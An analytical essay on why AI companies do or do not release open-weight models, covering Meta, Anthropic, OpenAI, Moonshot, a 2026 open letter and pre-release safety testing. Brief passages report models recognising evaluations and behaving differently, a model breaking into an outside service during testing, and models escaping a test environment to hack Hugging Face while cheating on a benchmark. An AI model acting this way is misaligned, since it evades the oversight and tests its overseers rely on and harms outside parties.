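Most of this is an argument for wide access, and open weights are only one way to provide it. Meta could give everyone equal access to a superintelligent lawyer through a free closed service, but Meta could still withdraw the service or change how it behaves. Open weights would limit that power. However, the essay promises only "some" open models, and Meta has so far held back its strongest.

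The comparison with lawyers is also weaker for other dangers. Two sides in court use their lawyers against each other at the same time. In computer security, a free model may find a flaw in a hospital's software, but an attacker can use the flaw until somebody installs the repair. Zuckerberg partly accepts this for the near term. He proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with technical staff, so that it can secure critical systems before the public gets access.

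Zuckerberg is more cautious about biological weapons. He writes that there are few precedents for judging the risk, and that governments would find it easier to control dangerous materials than knowledge. He says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. After an open release, however, Meta could adjust only its future models, whereas it can change a closed service overnight. Reliable testing before release therefore matters more for open models. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found that the original Muse Spark showed signs of recognising tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

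In October Meta announced that Muse Spark Open, after extra safety training, met the release thresholds in its safety framework, with a full evaluation report to follow. Meta has also given its board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check whether each model meets them. This limits Zuckerberg's discretion, although he controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the board.

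*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports differing criticisms of the essay. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from AI, asked why Meta thought anybody could control something far more capable than people. He pointed to recent incidents in which AI models had hacked other companies, including one in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside service during testing. The Next Web traced that incident to a testing supplier that had left its systems online with safeguards disabled. Aguirre wants governments to pause advanced AI development. If he is right that nobody can control such systems, neither spreading them among many owners nor leaving them with a few closed laboratories solves the problem.

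Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open AI matters, because the public needs capable tools to defend voting and benefits systems against AI-assisted hacking. But he argued that if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open. He wanted open AI to have support from outside companies like Meta, and as much competition as possible.

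## Developers whose product is the model

A company that makes its money selling models should want complementary goods, such as computing power, to be cheap, but not models. Anthropic fits this prediction closely. It sells access to its Claude models, directly and through the large cloud providers, and does not release the weights. In July 2026 its Fable model cost $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune (2026), while Kimi K3 cost $15.

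Anthropic also did not sign the 24 July open letter on open weights. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies had signed it by the time of writing. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first, but added their names over the weekend.

### Anthropic's statement

On 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Reports had suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they are useful to businesses, developers and researchers and cost them nothing beyond the computing power.

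He also thought a ban would not address the dangers that worry him. His main worry is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether a model's weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services.

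Amodei's secondary worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, acting against their developers' intentions. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones on both counts, whichever country they come from. Developers find it very hard to put guardrails on open weights or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them after release. But banning American businesses from using them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

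Amodei asked for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wrote that testing should establish whether open models are more dangerous, and that new training methods might make them safer. Testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part. He thought China might do so for biological weapons, which it also has an interest in preventing.

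Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence takes years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of such a defence.

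In the passage Willison quotes, the letter's signatories reply to part of this. They argue that closed models can also fail or be misused in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights do let many more researchers look for weaknesses, but the developer cannot fix those weaknesses in copies that other people already have.

Lambert took a position between the two in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He thought the harm would have been relatively minor even if Anthropic had released Claude Mythos, its strongest model, with open weights that July. But because far stronger models are coming, he wanted the best ones to stay closed for several months before similar open models appear.

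### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

A company can oppose a ban and still gain from the alternatives it proposes. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese developers that make the strongest free substitutes for Claude. If open and closed models face the same tests, open models may also be less likely to pass, because their developers cannot count on monitoring users or closing accounts. That reflects a real difference in risk, but it would also give developers of closed models a commercial advantage.

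Lambert argues that strong open models reduce closed developers' profit margins, which leaves them less money for the next model and makes investors value them less. Anthropic has a lot to lose. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that the company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

However, the same article points out that OpenAI and Google depend on the same business model, and both signed the letter. Revenue from closed models therefore cannot fully explain Anthropic's refusal. Google has a cloud business that benefits from open models, and OpenAI had released one itself. Signing a letter about government policy also didn't oblige either company to publish its best model. Not everyone at OpenAI was enthusiastic. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had just warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead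 to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Amodei's proposal would burden Anthropic too, because its models are among the most capable and would be among the first to need testing. The policy he supports on safety grounds also serves his company's interest, but Anthropic's revenue is not evidence about whether a capable model helps attackers more than defenders in biology.

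### Why OpenAI released gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models with 117 billion and 21 billion weights. They were its first open language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that the larger one nearly matched o4-mini, one of its cheaper closed models, on the main reasoning tests. The larger model could run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needed 16 gigabytes. Two days later, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a closed model.

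OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss described open models as a complement to its hosted ones. They could be complements in the economic sense, since a hospital, for example, might use gpt-oss on private records and pay for GPT-5 when it needs a stronger model. OpenAI made the free models compatible with its own programming interface so that customers could easily combine them with its hosted models, and it directed developers who wanted images or built-in tools to its paid service. But for customers who had been paying for o4-mini, gpt-oss was mainly a substitute, because it was free and of similar quality. If they switched, OpenAI would have to sell more of its stronger models to replace the lost revenue.

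Competition is a better explanation for the timing. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on releasing weights. His full answer, reproduced by Willison, added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the issue wasn't the company's highest priority. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, wrote that gpt-oss was clearly a strategic response to growing competition from open models. Altman said he was excited for the world to build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values.

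Altman gave a less generous motive in an older email. In October 2022 he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3, small enough for consumer hardware, before Stability AI or someone else did. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models, and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Willison (2026) published the passage.

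The strategy in the email doesn't need a complement. A free model takes away the income that a new competitor could expect from a model of the same quality, while OpenAI keeps selling better ones. Parker and Van Alstyne described the same tactic, in which a firm gives away a substitute to lower a competitor's profits. OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time, and by August 2025 free Chinese models were already depriving new competitors of that income. So the email shows that OpenAI had considered this use of open models, but not that it was the reason for gpt-oss.

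OpenAI limited what it gave away. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis observed that the company had built its open models only from publicly known components, so competitors would learn little about its closed models. OpenAI also tested what an attacker could do with the weights. Its staff used the company's own training methods, which few attackers could match, to retrain the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data until it no longer refused dangerous requests. The retrained model still did not reach the level that OpenAI's safety framework classes as high capability, and the results informed the decision to release. A stronger model might fail the same test, so OpenAI has a safety reason as well as a commercial one for keeping its best models closed.

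In October 2025 OpenAI followed with gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the same two models that sort text according to a safety policy the user writes. These did little for developers who wanted a better general model. According to the investor Tunguz, the programming company Cursor in 2026 chose Moonshot's eight-week-old Kimi K2.5 over the eight-month-old gpt-oss as the base for its own model.

### Stability AI's missing advantage

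Stability AI had hoped to make its money from hosting and customization. Both services complement an image model, but the company had no advantage in supplying them. Like a compute seller with many competitors, it stood to gain almost nothing from a free model.

Stability bore all the costs itself. Forbes reported in 2024 that the company had been on course to spend $99 million on computing power in 2023 and to take in only $11 million. In December 2023 Stability started asking businesses to pay for a membership if they used its newer models commercially. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned three months later, and new investors rescued the company in June 2024.

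Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion then founded Black Forest Labs, which released its Flux model in three versions in August 2024. The company sold the best version only as a service, published a second for non-commercial use, and released a third, fast version under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The founders had seen the first strategy fail. They still gave models away, but kept back the one they hoped to make money from.

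### Moonshot's shortage of machines

Moonshot gives away its best model, but its income is growing. It sells subscriptions to its Kimi assistant and charges developers for access to its models. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* gives figures for Moonshot and three other Chinese developers that release weights.

| Developer | Reported income |
|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Over $300 million in annual recurring revenue, mid-June 2026 |
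| Z.ai | $1.6 billion in annual recurring revenue, August 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over $800 million in annual recurring revenue, August 2026 |
| DeepSeek | About 475 million yuan (roughly $70 million) in actual revenue, January to July 2026 |

LatePost warns that "annual recurring revenue" can mean either income from subscriptions or recent sales multiplied up to a year, and that Z.ai and MiniMax have not made clear which they use. If Z.ai is multiplying up recent sales, it earned about as much in August as in the first half of the year. The figures also leave out costs, which are high for Moonshot. Still, none of these companies is in Stability's position of giving away a model that hardly anybody pays for.

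Within days of unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it did not have enough machines. This shortage gives it a practical reason to release the model openly, since other companies can then run K3 on machines they have already paid for. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that US export controls limit Chinese developers' computing power and make open weights more attractive to them, though they do not fully explain the choice.

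How much Moonshot gains depends on whether the hosts take its customers or find new ones. In the earlier example, a job on Kimi K3 sells for $45 and costs $25 to run on fully busy machines. Moonshot makes $20 if it runs the job itself, or $13.50 if a host runs it and hands over 30% of the revenue. If hosts run 100 jobs, Moonshot earns more this way as long as it would have served no more than 67 of them itself. If competition pushes the hosts' price down to $27, that limit falls to 40. A company that has to turn away subscribers is probably well below either limit, but one with plenty of spare machines might not be.

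Moonshot sells its K3 model and is helping to commoditize hosting, the model's complement. It lets many companies host K3, and their competition makes the model cheap to run. This arrangement resembles Microsoft's with the makers of personal computers more than Nvidia's release of free models. In September, China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reported that Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

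Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, expects the owners of computing power to become more important. In China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*, he predicted that once models perform about equally well, the bottleneck will be how quickly companies can build large "token factories". Open models could then win, he said, because more developers and distributors would build on them. He may be right, but the forecast is awkward for Moonshot, because if computing power is scarce and good models are plentiful, most of the profit should go to the cloud companies.

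### DeepSeek, Mistral and Reflection

DeepSeek also sells access to its models, but very cheaply. In July 2026, its V4 model cost $0.87 per million output tokens, about a seventeenth of K3's price. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early work, so it could train models for years without needing customers. According to LatePost, its revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about ten times its revenue in all of 2025. That revenue is still small for a company valued at around $74 billion.

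The French developer Mistral sells a paid assistant and access to its models, and it helps banks, governments and manufacturers adapt models and run them on their own machines. In 2025 it also announced a computing service with 18,000 Nvidia chips. A free model can bring customers to all of these services, and a buyer who wants help with a Mistral model has an obvious reason to ask Mistral. Yet the company has not always opened its flagship models. Its first model, in September 2023, was open, but its flagship of February 2024, Mistral Large, was closed. In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0. By then the best Chinese models were free, so Mistral had less to lose by opening its own.

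Reflection AI, an American start-up, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open models that could compete with the best closed ones. It had not released a large model at the time. It planned to publish the weights, keep its training data and methods private, and earn money from large companies and governments that wanted to build their own systems on its models. Like Stability's, this plan depends on customers paying the developer for help even though they can download the model. Large organisations may be better customers than Stability's hobbyists, since they need support contracts and someone to hold responsible.

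### Users, recruits and trust

Lambert doubts that openness is the core strategy of most Chinese developers. He thinks they want to build the best models they can, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and first released weights because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from customers around San Francisco. There is good evidence that this worked for Moonshot. Besides Cursor, the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for simpler work, and the American start-up Thinking Machines used it to produce early training data for its own model, as Fortune reported. In February, TechNode (2026) reported that Moonshot's overseas revenue had passed its domestic revenue. Paid advertising might have achieved some of this, but probably not among engineers who wanted to test the model themselves.

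One of Kimi K2's developers gave a similar reason in a blog post, which Kellogg (2025) excerpted in translation in *Bluesky Thread*. The developer put reputation first, saying that a closed K2 would have attracted much less discussion. The developer also said that outsiders had, within 24 hours, made a version for Apple's computers and a compressed one with four bits per weight, work that Moonshot did not have the staff to do.

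Reputation can attract staff as well as customers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that sharing it helps a company attract talent. Nobody has measured how many researchers joined DeepSeek or Moonshot for this reason. A company could also get much of the benefit by publishing papers, so recruitment explains openness in general better than it explains releasing weights.

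Distrust of Chinese services gives Chinese developers another reason to release their weights, one that American developers lack. A foreign bank that will not send its data to a Chinese company can still run K3 on its own machines or rent it from an American host. Fireworks charges 50% more for a US version, which suggests that location matters to some customers. Even with open weights, James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American that users may not know what is in such a model or whether it could send their data elsewhere. A file of weights cannot send anything by itself, but a model that controls other software could misuse that software. Moonshot's overseas sales show, however, that many foreign customers are willing to buy from it directly.

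### The Chinese state and the investors

Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the same week Moonshot unveiled K3. Lambert sees this as part of China's familiar policy of spreading a technology first and profiting later, as it did with cars and solar panels. But the companies started releasing open models earlier. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, seven months before the government's "AI Plus" plan promised to support open-source communities.

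In July 2026, however, ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* reported that Chinese authorities had met leading technology companies to discuss restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The authorities have the power to impose such restrictions. After regulators changed the rules, Moonshot had to replace its offshore holding company with a Chinese one before it could file to sell shares in Hong Kong, according to China Money Network and The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. State policy therefore better explains why Chinese companies can keep releasing weights than why they began.

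The complements argument applies to these developers most directly through their investors' other businesses. Tencent, like Alibaba, owns shares in Moonshot and rents out computing power. China Mobile, which also has a cloud business, invested in May. Such an investor could lose money on its Moonshot shares and still gain overall if free models brought enough customers to its cloud. Similarly, Nvidia, which led Reflection's $2 billion round and owns part of Mistral, sells chips to whoever runs their models.

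There is no public evidence that any of these investors asked for open weights, and Alibaba's behaviour counts against the idea that a start-up's release is part of an investor's strategy. Alibaba kept its largest Qwen models closed while Moonshot gave its best ones away. If Alibaba wanted free models mainly to increase use of its cloud, it could have started with its own. The rise in Moonshot's valuation, from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $35 billion after K3, is also reason enough to back an open developer, even for an investor with no plan to sell computing power.

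### Conviction and the limits of the theory

Some of these people also think openness is right, or produces better work. The K2 developer argued that closed chatbots can hide a weak model behind many specialised ones and complicated instructions, whereas an open model has to be good on its own. Moonshot said it released K3 to spread the most advanced AI and promote research, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Liang called open source more a matter of culture than of business. Such statements are weak evidence of conviction when openness also brings users. The best evidence is a company that stays open even when this visibly hurts its business. DeepSeek comes closest, because it had a rich parent, charged very little and asked hosts for nothing. Moonshot added a fee for hosts as soon as it had a model they badly wanted.

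The theory of complements can be tested only if a complement is a product that customers buy alongside the model and that the developer or its owner sells at a profit. When a free model spreads, its developer also gains reputation, recruits, demand for a later paid model and a higher share price. These benefits could all be called complements, but then no release could contradict the theory.

On that definition, Mistral is a reasonable fit, and so is Thinking Machines, which sells a service for adapting open models and released one of its own in July 2026. Stability had the right kind of product but no advantage in selling it. Moonshot fits only partly, because much of its business is selling the model itself to subscribers and hosts. OpenAI's gpt-oss is harder to call a complement, because it competes with some of the company's paid models and the timing of its release had more to do with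 DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own releases are the hardest to explain this way. The theory explains Nvidia's investment in Reflection better than it explains how the start-up hopes to make money.

Moonshot's planned share sale may show how much its current investors matter to its decision to release open weights. The company hopes to raise $3 billion, and most buyers of the new shares will have no cloud computing capacity to sell. They will gain from open weights only if Moonshot itself earns more by releasing its next model's weights than by keeping them private.

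## Whether complements predict who pushes and what is released

In late July 2026, hundreds of companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter in favour of open weights, within about ten days. The letter is therefore a broader test of the theory of complements than the history of any one company. The theory predicts that companies selling chips, cloud computing or applications would sign, and that companies that earn their money from closed models would not.

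### The origin of the letter

According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July at a much lower price than comparable models. Within days, parts of the Trump administration were again discussing restrictions on Chinese AI. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described several plans that officials had dropped the year before. One would have put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, requiring American companies to get a licence to deal with them. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Some of the officials who opposed such plans had since left.

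The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a later New York Times report on the lobbying behind these discussions. According to that report, OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese competitors, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two would succeed and lock in their market position, so they worked out a joint response in calls and private messages. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban, but it openly supports other measures that would hold back Chinese competitors, so the report can still be true. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.

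Microsoft shepherded the letter, according to Willison, and Huang shared it on 24 July. The signatories argue against restricting open-weight models in general and do not mention China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, however, noted that nobody in Washington was pushing for such broad restrictions, and that officials were concerned about Chinese models, most of which happen to be open. The broad wording made the letter easier to sign, because a company could oppose "premature restrictions" without defending Moonshot.

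In the text Nvidia published, the signatories also ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. If the government pays for a start-up's computing, much of the money will go to Nvidia and the cloud companies, so the request fits the theory well. But a university with nothing to sell would probably ask for the same things.

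The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' own. That month, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because of security concerns, so it used open models it could run itself. This is good evidence that a defender can need a model it controls, but it doesn't settle whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall, which Amodei disputes.

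The letter's defence of distillation surprised Willison. The signatories call it a widely used technique and want targeted laws and contracts to deal with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". The subject was sensitive because Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science and technology office, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Companies that buy or host models gain from distillation because it helps cheap models catch up with expensive ones. OpenAI has more to lose, and its terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models. It could still sign because the letter leaves open whether breaking such terms is unlawful.

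The administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. The letter may have contributed, though officials were also preparing for Xi Jinping's visit in September. In August the government announced a framework for cooperating with developers before they release advanced models, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that restrictions on Chinese models remained a matter for separate negotiations.

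### Who signed

Almost none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, reports that none did, but Meta had begun charging developers for its closed Muse Spark 1.1 two weeks earlier, and Microsoft resells OpenAI's models. The table sorts the best-known signatories by their main business and adds some notable absentees.

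| Main business | Among the first 25 | Signed by 3 August | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Nvidia, Dell | AMD, Intel, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo | Apple |
| Cloud computing and hosting | Microsoft, Telnyx | Amazon, Google, CoreWeave, Together AI, Fireworks AI | Oracle |
| Models | Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs | OpenAI, Cohere, AI21 | Anthropic |
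| Applications | Meta, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Box, CrowdStrike | SAP, Workday, Uber, DoorDash | Salesforce |

IBM and Hugging Face, also among the first 25, belong in several rows. The other eight were three investment firms, three non-profits and industry groups, the mining company Mariana Minerals, and Arena, which ranks AI models. By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia.

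Chip makers, cloud companies and application developers signed in large numbers, as the theory predicts, but so did almost everyone else. The introduction used fifteen American and European companies as examples of the four layers, and the theory predicts that all of them except OpenAI and Anthropic would sign. It is right about thirteen and wrong about OpenAI, which signed, and Salesforce, which did not. A guess that every company would sign would also have been right about thirteen.

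The order in which companies signed is less informative than it looks, because some were probably late only because nobody had asked them earlier. On the day the letter was published, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, and that these closed-model leaders had the most to gain from a crackdown. But AMD, Intel, Together AI and Fireworks were missing too, and they had strong reasons to want free models. Two days later, IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026) counted 50 signatories, with AMD and Google among the new names.

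### The companies that don't fit

OpenAI hesitated for less time than most accounts suggest. 杨's *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* reports that on the Friday of publication, Altman welcomed Huang's post and said he wanted the United States to win in both open and closed models, while OpenAI's name was still missing. Axios wrote that the company joined over the weekend. But Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), dated that same Friday, already listed OpenAI among 32 signatories.

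OpenAI mainly sells closed models, and its reason for signing may have had nothing to do with complements. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggested that OpenAI feared a government that decides which models companies may offer. In June the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's closed models off the market, and OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials before releasing one of its own. A ban on Kimi K3 would have helped OpenAI's sales, but it would also have strengthened a power that officials could later use against the company.

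The New York Times reported that OpenAI also lobbied for restrictions on Chinese competitors in the same weeks. If the report is right, the lobbying would not contradict the letter, which never mentions China, but it would make OpenAI's signature a poor guide to what the company wanted. OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models have a role, and that China's progress is a reason for a national framework.

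Google's late signature is also misleading if its executives helped to prepare the campaign. Google has closed models to protect and a large cloud business that gains from open ones, so the theory could have fit the outcome whether or not Google signed.

Amazon had not signed when the list reached 50 names. IT之家 relayed Forbes's explanation that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, but Amazon signed within a week. Google, which also owns part of Anthropic, had signed by then too, so a stake in Anthropic did not prevent a company from supporting open weights. Amazon also profits from hosting other developers' models.

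Apple, Oracle and Salesforce did not sign, although they should all want cheap models because they sell computers, cloud computing and business software, respectively. Oracle and Salesforce have reasons to protect closed developers, since OpenAI is a very large customer of Oracle's and Salesforce has invested in Anthropic. But Microsoft and Amazon signed despite having closer ties to the same two developers. Apple's reason is unclear, and its lawyers may have seen no benefit in joining.

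One signatory, the programming-tools company Replit, was unusually frank about its economic interest. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that everyone in the industry would welcome this, given what companies were spending on AI. Catasta also said that a ban would set an awful precedent and that Kimi K3 had done very well in Replit's early tests of design work. Each of these is a reason for a company in Replit's position to sign, so we can't tell from its signature which mattered most.

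A signature is weak evidence because the letter commits nobody to releasing a model, and many of the signatories have none to release. Some signatories also depend on the organisers. Nvidia has invested in Mistral and Reflection, and many smaller companies buy from Microsoft or sell through it. Interconnects AI also signed, so Lambert, who analyses open models in Interconnects, is not a neutral observer of this campaign.

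### An earlier fight in California

Legislation is a better test of what companies want, because a law would impose burdens on them. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required their developers to adopt plans for preventing catastrophic harm and allowed the state's attorney general to sue those that failed to comply. The bill did not ban open weights, but developers that released them would have found it harder to show that they had taken reasonable care, because they could not monitor or withdraw their models.

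Meta opposed the bill and argued that it would discourage open releases. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, two investors that later signed the 2026 letter, also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, received some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. These positions fit the theory. But OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill, although both kept their best models closed. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks. Elon Musk supported the bill five months after xAI, his AI company, published the weights of its Grok-1 model. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

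OpenAI and Anthropic sold the same kind of product but took different sides in both 2024 and 2026, so their source of revenue cannot explain the difference. OpenAI's general resistance to binding rules fits its behaviour on both occasions. Anthropic's founders have long put more weight on catastrophic risks, which fits the company's behaviour, though it may also have expected to meet new requirements more easily than its competitors.

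### What companies release

Releases are stronger evidence than signatures because a company that releases weights gives up something it might have sold. The next table compares seven developers. Delay means the time between offering a model as a closed service and publishing the weights of that model or one of similar ability.

| Company | Sells mainly | Strongest models | Strongest open-weight model | Delay | Training data and code |
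|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nemotron 3 Ultra | None | Much of both published |
| Meta | Advertising | Muse Wonder Full | Muse Spark Open | About ten weeks | Mostly private |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing | Gemini family | Gemma 4 | 12 to 18 months | Mostly private |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, model access | GPT-6 family | gpt-oss-120b | About four months | Mostly private |
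| Anthropic | Subscriptions, model access | Claude Fable and Mythos | None | | Private |
| Moonshot | Subscriptions, model access | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11 days for Kimi K3 | Mostly private |
| DeepSeek | Model access | V4 | V4 | None for R1 | Mostly private |

The figure for Google is an estimate by SmarterX that compares the abilities of models from two separate families, Gemma and Gemini. The four-month figure for OpenAI makes it look more open than it is. OpenAI matched gpt-oss to o4-mini, a cheaper model it had launched in April 2025, and by December 2026 gpt-oss was sixteen months old. The table leaves out Amazon because Ergo, its first open-weight model, had been available for only a few days.

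The theory predicts releases better than it predicts signatures. Nvidia, which earns almost nothing from models, gives away its best one immediately and publishes much of what others need to build their own. Anthropic earns almost all its revenue from models and releases none of them openly. OpenAI and Google openly release only models that are too small or too old to threaten their main products. But Nvidia has never had a model that could compete with the best closed ones, so it is unclear whether it would still publish the weights on the first day if Nemotron 5 could earn billions of dollars as a paid service.

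Moonshot and DeepSeek are the clear exceptions, since they sell access to models yet give away their best ones. Google, by contrast, has complements to sell, because it designs chips and rents out computing power, yet it has the longest delay in the table. A developer's behaviour seems to depend less on which layers it occupies than on how much its lead over free models is worth. This is close to Habibi's prediction, and Meta's releases fit it too.

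### Old models, short delays and no promises

Companies with paid models now usually sell a model first and publish it, or something like it, later. xAI published Grok-1 about four months after launching it, and Grok 2 after about a year. Meta followed the same order with Muse Spark 1.2. Alexandr Wang said the newer Muse Wonder was kept closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

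A delay can serve both commercial and safety purposes. In the ten weeks before it opened Muse Spark 1.2, Meta earned fees from the model and could watch how people misused it while it could still intervene. An outsider who sees only the dates cannot tell which purpose decided the length of the delay. A company that cared only about safety would presumably wait longer to open more dangerous models, while one that cared only about revenue would wait until customers had moved on to its next product. So far, both motives have usually been reasons to hold back the same model, because the most capable model tends to be both the most dangerous and the most profitable.

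Companies also change their practice when it suits them. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba have each kept a flagship model closed after opening earlier ones, and Meta and Mistral then returned to open releases. A hospital that has built its systems on an open model can keep its copy, but it has no right to the next version. Nvidia has promised a regular supply of new models, but customers cannot enforce that promise.

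Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls this "strategic market openness", a way for a leading company to organise its relations with the businesses that use its technology without having to give up power over them. Some critics call much of it "openwashing", in which companies claim the ethical credit of open source without meeting its standards. Foster is more optimistic, because even partly open models let other companies learn and reduce their costs, and expects competition for technological leadership to sustain the practice. The frequent reversals suggest that openness will continue across the industry, though any particular company may stop releasing open models.

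Companies guard training data most consistently. Nvidia publishes its data, which makes sense because it sells chips to anyone who trains a model, whereas Moonshot would be helping its direct competitors. A simpler reason to withhold data is that publishing it shows authors and newspapers, many of whom are suing, exactly which of their works a developer copied.

### Safety tests before release

The public record of testing is more detailed for Meta than for most developers of large open models. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated 9 July, the day Meta released the closed model. Before Meta applied safeguards, the model reached the "high risk" threshold in Meta's safety framework, though not for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer control the AI. Meta released the model after concluding that several layers of protection had reduced the risk to "moderate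 or lower".

Version 1.2 followed in August. Meta published that version's weights in October, after extra safety training, with detailed test results in the model card but before the full evaluation report was available. Meta's report on the original Muse Spark was also late, by twenty days, but Meta could still have withdrawn that model if outside experts had found a serious mistake.

OpenAI set a demanding precedent in 2025. Altman announced an open-weight model in March, but in July the company postponed it indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. Moonshot published Kimi K2 the same week, so OpenAI accepted a delay just as a strong competitor appeared. Before the August release, OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss dangerous. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open weight language models since GPT-2 with gpt-oss* calls this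 test "worst-case fine-tuning". Such tests matter more for open models than measuring how often the finished version refuses, because an attacker with the weights will start by removing the refusals. Meta's October announcement mentions strong safeguards but does not describe an attempt to train them away.

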